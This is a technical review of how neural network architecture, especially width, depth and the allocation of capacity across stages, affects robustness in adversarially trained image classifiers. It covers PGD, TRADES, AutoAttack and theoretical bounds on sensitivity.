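# Architecture and model design in adversarially trained networks

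## Adversarial training and the parts of an image classifier

Adversarial training teaches neural networks to resist inputs that someone has altered to fool them. It changes each training example slightly, in the direction that most increases the network's error, and trains the network to give the right answer anyway. How resistant the network becomes depends on the loss function, the data, and the network's size, shape and components. Nearly all the evidence on the effect of network design comes from image classification, where a network assigns each picture one label from a fixed list.

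The experiments use three datasets of labelled images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 10 and 100 classes respectively, each contain 60,000 color images of 32 × 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet is far larger and harder, with over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most experiments use CIFAR-10 because adversarial training takes a lot of computation.

### How a small perturbation flips a label

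A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The usual perturbation budget, ε, is 8/255, so an attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, a change that is hard to see. On ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255.

A very simple classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a cat picture scores +0.5. The attacker lowers each number that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each number that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 0.96. The score drops to −0.46, and the output becomes "dog". Random changes of the same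 size would mostly cancel, typically shifting the score by about 0.02.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that deep networks are vulnerable because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing each pixel by at most ε can move the score by as much as ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs.

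### The training objective

Nearly all later work uses the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \ell(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, and 𝔼 for the average over the data distribution 𝒟. The perturbation is δ, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value among its entries. The loss ℓ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training.

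Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓℓ measures how the loss responds to each number in the image. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and α is the step size. The projection Π clips the result back to within ε of the original image. The attack usually starts from a random point in that range, and PGD-20 means 20 steps. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) use a typical CIFAR-10 setup, training with 10 steps of 2/255 and testing with PGD-20.

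After the attack, the training procedure treats the perturbation as a constant and updates the weights by ordinary gradient descent on the perturbed image. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues observed that the adversarial loss still falls steadily in practice. Their wide CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under the PGD-20 attack. With ordinary training, the same network reached 95.2% on clean images.

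A popular alternative is TRADES, a loss that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived by splitting the errors under attack into two groups: images the network gets wrong anyway, and images it gets right but which lie within ε of a decision boundary. The loss has a term for each:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(x),y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

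The first term is cross-entropy on the clean image, with f(x) the network's probabilities over the labels. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they agree. The second term therefore penalizes any change of prediction, whatever the correct label. The weight β sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 5 for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 44.7% to 50.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 81.7%. Changing β alone produced these shifts, and many published comparisons of architectures let the training recipe vary along with the architecture.

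### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. An image is truly robust if the network labels it correctly and no perturbation within the budget changes that label. An attack can show that such a perturbation exists, but a failed attack does not show that none exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate, and a weak attack can make it too high.

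Plain PGD is sometimes weak for dull numerical reasons. Multiply all of a network's output scores by 1,000 and every label stays the same, but the probability of the predicted class rounds to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy then rounds to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified this failure along with another, the fixed step size. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks:

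- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same method with a loss that rescaling the scores cannot affect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the network, up to 5,000 times per image.

The evaluation covered more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points.

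AutoAttack has since become the standard measure, and figures from PGD-20 alone are somewhat suspect. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin et al., 2020) describes a large network, trained with a variant loss called MART, that scored 71.08% under PGD-20 but 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks.

That network showed a moderate form of gradient masking, in which a defense looks robust only because its gradients mislead the attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced the problem to operations with no useful derivative, randomness inside the network, and very long chains of computation in which gradients vanish or explode. Seven of the nine defenses they examined from one 2018 conference relied on gradient masking. Their warning signs include a one-step attack beating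 a many-step attack, and an attack without gradients beating one that has them. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defense can pass checks for these signs and still mask its gradients.

The better test is an adaptive attack, which a person designs for a particular defense. If a network passes its input through a filter that has no derivative, the attacker can apply the filter unchanged on the forward pass and use a smooth approximation to compute gradients. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defenses they studied, although nearly all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. One of the defenses was purely architectural. It used an activation function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets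 the rest to zero, so that tiny input changes make the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack is therefore a minimum test, and a network with an unusual component also needs an attack designed for that component.

Robust accuracy also depends on when in training it is measured. In ordinary training, test accuracy tends to keep improving or level off, but in adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test set peaks and then falls while robust accuracy on the training set still rises. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They measured a fall in robust test accuracy from 56.8% at its peak to 48.6% at the end of training on CIFAR-10, and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet. Stopping plain PGD training early matched the gains of nearly all the newer methods, including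 TRADES. A comparison of one network at its peak with another at the end of training is therefore weak evidence about either design.

### The parts of the network

Most image classifiers in this field are convolutional. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, usually 3 × 3, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. These sums form a new grid, called a channel. Each layer computes many channels, with a separate grid of weights for each pair of input and output channels. A layer that turns 640 channels into 640 channels therefore needs 3 × 3 × 640 × 640 weights, or about 3.7 million. Doubling the channels throughout a network roughly quadruples its parameters.

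Two simpler operations, activation and normalization, are applied between convolutions. An activation function acts on each number separately. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without activation functions, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear map. Normalization keeps the numbers in a convenient range. The most common form, batch normalization, subtracts a channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed over the current batch of images, then applies a learned scale and shift.

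A residual block wraps a few of these operations in a shortcut. Its output is

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l)$$

where xₗ is the block's input and F is, in the basic version, two 3 × 3 convolutions, each preceded by normalization and ReLU. The bottleneck version puts a single 3 × 3 convolution between two 1 × 1 convolutions, which first reduce the number of channels and then restore it. Because the input passes straight through the sum, gradients can reach early layers without fading, and designers can stack many blocks.

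A stage is a group of consecutive blocks that work at the same image resolution. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) introduced the standard design in robustness research. The design has three stages, at 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 positions, with 16k, 32k and 64k channels, where k is the widening factor. In the name WRN-d-k, d is the depth in convolutional layers. With N basic blocks per stage, d = 6N + 4, because there are two convolutions in each of the 3N blocks, one at the network's input, and three that adjust the number of channels on the shortcuts.

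| Network | Blocks per stage | Channels in the three stages | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 4 | 160, 320, 640 | 36.5 million |
| WRN-34-20 | 5 | 320, 640, 1,280 | 186 million |
| WRN-70-16 | 11 | 256, 512, 1,024 | 267 million |

The last stage of WRN-28-10, a wide residual network, holds about three quarters of the network's parameters because its layers have the most channels. Wide residual networks made up most of the 2021 CIFAR-10 ranking on *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, so much of what researchers know about architecture concerns this one family.

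The main alternative is the vision transformer. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through layers of self-attention, which let each patch use information from the others. ViT, DeiT and Swin are common versions, and hybrids combine attention with convolution. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) benchmarks convolutional, transformer and hybrid models with 5 to 90 million parameters.

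### Sensitivity, and the two uses of the gradient

One quantity links the design of a network to its robustness. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, apply it to the loss within the perturbation budget. There L equals the largest size that the gradient ∇ₓℓ reaches; when the budget limits each pixel separately, that size is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. Along the straight line from x to x + δ the loss can rise no faster than L, and the line is at most ε long. Hence

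$$\ell(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\ell(\theta,x,y)\;\le\; L\,\|\delta\|_\infty\;\le\;\epsilon L$$

The same bound applies to the cat-and-dog classifier's score. Its L is 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.72, so ε times L is 0.96, exactly the shift that the attacker achieved. For a deep network the bound can be far from tight, so a large L does not prove that an attack will succeed. A small L is not good in itself either, since a network that gives every image the same answer has an L of zero. Some of the very small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD ended up doing this.

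A design that works well in ordinary training may still do badly in adversarial training, which uses the gradient with respect to the image to build its training examples. Ordinary training needs only the gradient with respect to the weights, so it doesn't select for designs with good image gradients. If the image gradient is poor, the attack is weak, and the network learns to withstand only weak attacks.

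Adversarial training also makes the weight update harder. Each change to the weights changes the worst-case perturbation, so the gradient can change abruptly from one update to the next. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) calls this gradient scattering and derives a bound on it with an extra term proportional to ε.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, separated the gradient's role in the attack from its role in the weight update. In a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) on ImageNet, they kept ReLU in the forward pass but replaced its derivative, which jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, with a smooth one when computing gradients. Using the smooth derivative only for the attack raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 34.5% but lowered clean accuracy by half a point. Using it only for the weight update raised robust accuracy to 35.8% and clean accuracy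 by 0.6 points. Using it for both gave 36.9% robust accuracy. In ordinary training, the same substitution raised clean accuracy only slightly, from 76.8% to 77.0%. The training attack in these experiments took a single step, and adding a second step with unmodified ReLU raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points, so part of the benefit on the attack side probably reflects how weak that attack was.

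## How large and how wide the network needs to be

Adversarial training has to put everything within ε of each training image on the right side of the boundary between classes, while ordinary training only has to put the image itself there. If images had just two pixels, the region around each one would be a square of side 2ε, and a straight line that separates the images might cut through several of the squares. A boundary that avoids every square has to bend more, and a network needs more capacity to represent it. Mądry and colleagues used this to explain why robust networks have to be large.

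They tested it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images of 28 × 28 pixels. Their smallest network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 channels, and a hidden layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled these numbers and trained each network against PGD with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest networks ended up giving every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate classifiers. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, converted the results to parameter counts. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10%, no better than guessing, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million.

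On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss remaining after adversarial training fell as the network grew. Larger networks trained only on clean images also resisted one-step attacks better, especially when the allowed perturbation was small. All these comparisons enlarged the network by widening its layers, so they don't show how best to divide capacity between depth and width.

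### Width, accuracy and stability

Wu and colleagues found that width has two opposite effects. They call an image stable if no perturbation within the budget changes the network's prediction, whether that prediction is right or wrong. Perturbation stability is the share of test images that are stable, and a robust image is both stable and correctly classified.

Suppose a narrow and a wide network each classify 1,000 test images, with these invented counts:

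| | Narrow network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and stable (robust) | 550 | 545 |
| Correct but unstable | 250 | 305 |
| Wrong but stable | 150 | 125 |
| Wrong and unstable | 50 | 25 |

Clean accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, so the wide network labels 50 more clean images correctly. But stability falls from 70% to 67%, and robust accuracy drops slightly, from 55% to 54.5%, so the gain disappears under attack.

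The real experiments gave similar results. Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, three times for each setting, and attacked them with PGD-20. The first three columns of results below use the usual TRADES weight, β = 6. The last two give results for the best of six weights between 6 and 21.

| Width factor | Clean accuracy (%) | Stability (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Best β | Robust accuracy at best β (%) |
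|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 | 9 | 48.01 |
| 5 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 | 12 | 55.61 |
| 10 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 | 18 | 56.43 |

Stability fell with width at every weight tested. Width 5's lead over width 10 at β = 6 is much less certain, because it is only 0.27 points and the results for width 10 varied by 0.39 points between runs. The order also reversed under three other attacks, where width 10 led by 0.5 to 0.9 points. Doubling the width from 5 to 10, which roughly quadruples the parameters, probably helped very little at this weight, while going from 1 to 5 had added more than six points.

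Stability also falls during training. An untrained network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable, but it must lose some stability to learn anything. Wu and colleagues attributed robust overfitting mostly to this decline, because clean accuracy held up much better late in training.

### Why wider networks are less stable

The rise in loss under attack is at most ε times the local Lipschitz constant, so Wu and colleagues asked how that constant depends on width. They used neural tangent kernel theory, which describes very wide networks whose weights hardly move from their random starting values. Such a network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, which makes it possible to analyze. For a fully connected ReLU network with H layers of m units, they proved that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has a size of at most order

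$$\sqrt{mH}$$

everywhere within the budget. Making the network ten times as wide raises this limit by a factor of about 3.2.

The lemma is weak evidence by itself, because an upper limit can rise while the quantity it bounds stays the same, and because real wide residual networks are convolutional and move far from their starting weights. The measurements are more convincing. Wu and colleagues recorded the largest input gradient over the ten attack steps throughout training, and it was generally larger in wider networks.

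Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, derived a limit with a different shape. For d inputs and one common way of setting the initial weights, the part that depends on width is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^3 m}{d}}\;e^{-m/H^3}$$

This expression grows with m at first, peaks at m = H³/2, and then shrinks toward zero. Extra width would then hurt smaller networks and help larger ones. But Zhu and colleagues measure the average response to random perturbations. An attacker picks the worst perturbation available, so a network can do well on their measure and still be easy to attack.

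### Raising the weight for wider networks

If wider networks lose stability, penalizing instability more should help. The best penalty weight, β, rose from 9 to 12 to 18 as the network widened. At its best β, the widest network had the highest robust accuracy, 2.25 points above its result at β = 6. A larger weight also helped plain PGD training after Wu and colleagues rewrote its loss as a clean term plus a weighted robustness term. Doubling that weight raised the widest network's robust accuracy from 50.12% to 55.78%.

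Researchers had usually tuned β on a small network and then reused it on a large one, because each trial on a large network is expensive. Width Adjusted Regularization avoids most of that cost. It rests on the observation that the best ratio between the two loss terms stays about the same across widths, even though the best β does not. The procedure is short:

1. Tune β on a thin network, and record the final ratio ζ of the clean loss to the robustness penalty.
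2. Train the wide network, and after each batch adjust β by

$$\beta \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\;\beta + 0.1\left(\zeta - \frac{\text{clean loss}}{\text{robustness penalty}}\right)\right)$$

When the ratio of the clean loss to the penalty is below ζ, the penalty is too large and the procedure raises β. In one example, a network with width factor 0.5 gave ζ = 30. On a network with width factor 10, the procedure then settled at β = 16.43, and the network reached 56.46% accuracy under PGD-20. This took 50 GPU hours, including tuning the thin network. Trying all six penalty weights by hand took 192 GPU hours and reached 56.43%.

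Raising β from 6 to 18 on the widest network added about 2.1 points under PGD, but only 1.4 under FAB and about half a point under Square Attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which targets the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels. Part of the improvement under PGD therefore seems specific to that attack. Under AutoAttack, the adjusted WRN-34-10 scored 54.73%, against 53.08% for the original TRADES network of the same size. With extra unlabeled images, doubling the width of WRN-28-10 raised the AutoAttack score from 60.02% to 61.84%. So widening the network still improves robustness under a strong attack, provided that the loss is retuned. A comparison that keeps β fixed across widths will understate the robustness of wide networks.

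### How many parameters a smooth fit requires

Bubeck and Sellke took a more abstract route and asked how many parameters any model needs to fit its training data smoothly. Take n training examples of d numbers each and a model f with p parameters. Let σ² be the noise in the labels, meaning the average squared error that even the best possible predictor would make. If the model's average squared error on the training data is below σ² by a margin η, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant satisfies

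$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. About n parameters are enough to fit n examples, but the Lipschitz constant is then at least of order √d. Keeping it constant takes about n × d parameters. For CIFAR-10, n × d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, which falls between the sizes of WRN-28-10 and WRN-34-20.

The proof is easiest to follow with random labels of +1 and −1. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it cannot often be close to both +1 and −1. A function with Lipschitz constant L is close to the rarer of the two values with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). If the function is chosen before the data are drawn, the chance that it fits all n examples is about exp(−nd/L²), because it has to be close to the rarer value on a large share of them. A model with p parameters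 can represent roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is negligible unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

This argument needs three assumptions. The labels must be noisy, since otherwise a smooth and perfectly accurate function might exist. The weights must be moderate in size, and the network's output must change smoothly with them. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, the property that smooth functions stay close to their average. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, but nobody has shown that photographs do.

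Later work has loosened two of these conditions. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that the law holds for two-layer ReLU networks without any limit on the weights, though the bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor. The law still requires a limit for deeper networks, because Bubeck and Sellke built three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate it. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, extended the law to inputs with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows. For these inputs, the original bound holds as long as the parameter count, with its logarithmic factors, stays within a fixed multiple of n. Beyond that point, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant drops to about n√d/p, so the theorem rules out a smooth fit only below about n√d parameters. With CIFAR-10's dimensions that would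 be 2.8 million, a much weaker requirement than 154 million.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments but called the comparison highly speculative. They replaced d = 784 with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, because images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. The law then predicts that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters, whereas the robust networks in the experiments had between 200,000 and 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. The estimate depends heavily on a guess about dimension. The law also concerns Euclidean distance and the fit to training data, whereas the experiments measure robust accuracy on test images with a limit on the change to each pixel.

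Models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in robustness, so having enough parameters does not guarantee a smooth model either. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, studied random features models, which are two-layer networks with a fixed, random first layer. With ordinary training on high-dimensional data, and for a broad class of activations, these models become more sensitive to their input as the number of examples grows, however many parameters they have. The tangent-kernel version of a two-layer network, another simplified model, does reach the smoothness that the law permits if its activation function is symmetric about zero.

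### When extra parameters hurt

Other theorems seem to point the opposite way. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) adversarially trained random features models to predict a noisy linear function. They derived an exact formula for the error under attack when the numbers of examples, inputs and parameters all grow in proportion. Without an attack, the largest models did best. With a weak attack and no label noise, the best model had somewhat more parameters than examples, and larger models did worse. With a strong attack, in the cases they examined, trained models of every size did worse than a model that always predicts zero.

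The effect also occurs without noise. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) analyzed linear regression with more inputs than examples and clean labels. The error in the learned weights has two parts, one along the true weights and one at right angles to them. The attacker may only make changes that preserve the true answer, so it exploits the right-angled part. A penalty on large weights shrinks that part faster than it increases the error along the true weights. A model trained with this penalty therefore has lower error under attack than one that fits the data exactly, and the best penalty grows with the ratio of inputs to examples. This resembles the need for a larger β in wide networks, although linear regression is a far simpler setting.

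Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved a result that covers every method that fits noisy data exactly, including large neural networks. Such a model reproduces the label noise at each training point, so an attacker can move a test input onto the nearby training point with the largest noise. A larger training set puts more points within the attacker's reach and can therefore make the model less robust. Without an attack, exact fitting need not reduce the rate at which error falls with more data.

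These theorems are consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's law, though they contradict the looser claim that adding parameters always improves robustness. The law gives how many parameters a model needs to fit noisy labels and also be smooth, and Peng and Yang show that fitting noisy labels exactly is a mistake. Hassani and Javanmard similarly note that a smaller model may leave some training error and have a small Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke note that their bound would not apply if training stopped once the error reached the noise level, and they connect this to the success of early stopping in adversarial training.

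No theorem here covers a deep convolutional network trained against PGD. In experiments, larger networks of this kind mostly do better, but there are exceptions in related settings. One comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), where training minimizes a proven upper limit on the error under attack. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, robust error fell from 6.51% to 4.79% as the width factor rose from 1 to 8, then climbed to 5.27% at 16. The paper attributes the increase to overfitting.

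### Growing the model, the data and the compute together

Overfitting becomes less of a problem with more training images, so the right size for a network depends on how much data it has. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from generative models. With N parameters, D images and high-quality data, the TRADES loss followed

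$$\mathcal{L}(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

A, B, a, b and E are constants fitted to the training runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the dataset grows, while E stays the same. Training took about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, compared with 6 × N × D for an ordinary language model, because a convolution reuses each weight at many positions and every attack needs several passes through the network.

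One can then solve for the best network size N and dataset size D for a given amount of computation. With high-quality synthetic images, both should grow at about the same rate, so with a hundred times more computation, each should be roughly ten times larger. With the poorest images, extra data helped less, and for the same increase in computation it was best to make the network about 29 times larger and the dataset only 3.5 times larger.

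By this standard, earlier record-setting networks were too big for their data. The previous leading design, WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, scored 70.69% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters on more images, using the same amount of computation, and reached 71.59%. The optimum is fairly flat, since a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss. The extra training is worthwhile for anyone who has to run the network many times afterwards.

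A WRN-94-16 with about 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% robust accuracy, compared with 71.07% for the previous best entry on RobustBench. Under Bubeck and Sellke's law, that many images would require more than a trillion parameters. But the law applies only if the network fits its training labels with error below the noise level, and a network that sees most images only once or twice is unlikely to do that.

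Making networks larger will not close the remaining gap with any realistic amount of computation. The fitted curves level off near 90% robust accuracy, and getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, several hundred million times as many as the best network used. Some of the last 10% may be impossible to gain. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network and judged, with help from GPT-4, that 727 no longer showed the labeled object clearly. If people classify all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would also be about 90%. The close match with the fitted curves may be partly luck, because the sample was only three people, all of whom worked on the project.

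Newer studies of scale look at other models or other kinds of perturbation. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the success rate of attacks on image models falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, largely regardless of how the models were trained. That figure is an average over random noise, masks, corrupted photographs and changes of style. None of these is computed from the model's gradient, so the result is little evidence of how size affects robustness to PGD or AutoAttack.

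Two studies of text models are more relevant to this question because they use adversarial training. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) studies models that match search queries to documents. After adversarial training, robustness improved along a smooth curve with model size and data size. After standard training, the adversarial results were too irregular to fit such a curve. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much computation it takes to defend spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The target was to limit the success rate of GCG, a gradient-guided search for misleading text, to 10% without losing more than two points of clean accuracy. Larger models reached this target with less defense computation relative to the computation used in their original training. No model reached it when trained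 against a weaker attack that inserts random text.

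## Depth and the division of capacity among stages

Two networks with the same number of parameters can differ by several points of robust accuracy, depending on which stages hold them. In a standard wide residual network, each new stage doubles the channels and halves the height and width of the grid, so a block uses about the same number of operations in every stage, but its parameters quadruple from one stage to the next. The last stage of WRN-34-10 therefore accounts for about a third of the operations but about 35 million of the 46 million parameters.

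### Shrinking the last stage

WRN-34-10 has five blocks in each of its three stages. Huang and colleagues tried all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage, training each network against PGD on CIFAR-10 and testing it with PGD-20. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by about six points, and some were more robust than networks with more than 80 million. The best network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and 22 million parameters, less than half as many as WRN-34-10, which ranked 45th.

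The exact ranks mean little, because retraining the same network can shift its score by a few tenths of a point. A more reliable pattern is that all of the top five networks had only one or three blocks in the last stage. Huang and colleagues also changed one stage at a time, leaving five blocks in each of the other two. Removing blocks from the first or second stage lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it. The 9-7-1 network has fewer parameters but needs about 13% more operations per image, because it has 17 blocks instead of 15.

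Narrowing the last stage reduces both parameters and computation. A network with widening factors of 10, 10 and 4 in the three stages has 17 million parameters and needs roughly a quarter fewer operations than WRN-34-10. It reached 54.99% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with about 52% for WRN-34-10. Reducing the last factor further, from 4 to 2, lowered robustness, and a network with no last stage scored two points below the standard one. Huang and colleagues combined their five best depth settings with their five best width settings, but none of the 25 resulting networks beat the 10-10-4 network.

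Scaling the widths of the 10-10-4 network had little effect on its robust accuracy over a wide range. Halving all the widths reduced the network to 4.3 million parameters, but its robust accuracy was 54.07%, still better than that of the standard network with ten times as many parameters. Doubling them gave 68 million parameters and 55.35% robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues called the doubled version WRN-34-R and compared it with WRN-34-12, which has nearly the same number of parameters. Under AutoAttack, WRN-34-R was more accurate by 0.9 points after PGD training and by 1.6 points after TRADES.

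Equal parameters did not mean equal computation, though, because WRN-34-R moves channels into the early stages, where the grids are large. A different team, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, trained both networks again with TRADES, along with two larger standard ones, and averaged three runs of each:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 (%) | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 (%) |
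|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 | 9.6 | 51.97 | 25.47 |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 | 19.1 | 53.23 | 26.31 |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 | 18.6 | 52.63 | 26.28 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 38.8 | 52.80 | 26.12 |

WRN-46-14 is the fairer comparison for WRN-34-R if computation is the constraint. The lead of WRN-34-R then shrinks to 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and disappears on CIFAR-100, but it still has almost 50% fewer parameters and is no less robust.

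The same change helped other designs slightly. Huang and colleagues cut the last stage of VGG-11, an older network without shortcuts, to 40% of its channels. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 39.8% to 40.7%, and the parameter count fell from 9.2 million to 5.8 million. In DenseNet-121, where every layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its stage, the gain was 0.2 points. On ImageNet, they narrowed the last stage of a ResNet-50 and widened the whole network to restore its size. This raised accuracy under a 10-step attack from 30.5% to 31.1%.

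### A bound that multiplies over layers

To explain these results, Huang and colleagues derived an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant L of the network's output. A change in the input passes through the layers one after another. Each layer can enlarge it by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and ReLU cannot enlarge it at all. L is therefore at most the product of these singular values. For a matrix of independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ, random matrix theory limits the expected largest singular value. A fully connected network with H layers, where layer j has mⱼ units, then satisfies

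$$L \;\le\; \prod_{j=1}^{H}\left(\sqrt{m_{j-1}}+\sqrt{m_j}\right)\sigma_j$$

A residual block can amplify a change in its input by a factor of at most 1 plus the product of the limits for the layers inside it. The 1 comes from the shortcut, which passes the change through unaltered.

Huang and colleagues concluded from this formula that wider and deeper networks are more sensitive. For width, the conclusion depends on how σ changes as layers widen. Suppose every layer has m units, so that each factor is 2√m·σ. If σ stays fixed, making the network four times as wide doubles every factor, and the bound for ten layers grows about a thousandfold. But designers normally shrink the initial weights as layers widen. The most common rule, He initialization, sets σ = √(2/m). Each factor then equals 2√2, or about 2.83, at any width, so the bound no longer depends on width, though each extra layer still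 multiplies it by 2.83.

Trained weights need not follow the initialization rule. Huang and colleagues found that the weights they inspected in a trained WRN-34-10 still looked roughly Gaussian, but their spread, σ, depends on training. Weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, lowers both σ and the bound. If σ falls below 1/(2√m), each factor is less than 1, and adding a layer without a shortcut lowers the bound.

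The bound also does not single out the last stage. In the version for convolutions, each factor depends on both grid size and the number of channels. For WRN-34-10, the factor is about 784σ for a typical layer in the first stage and 354σ for one in the last. Removing a layer from the first stage should therefore lower the bound more, but in the experiments the first stage was the wrong place to remove layers.

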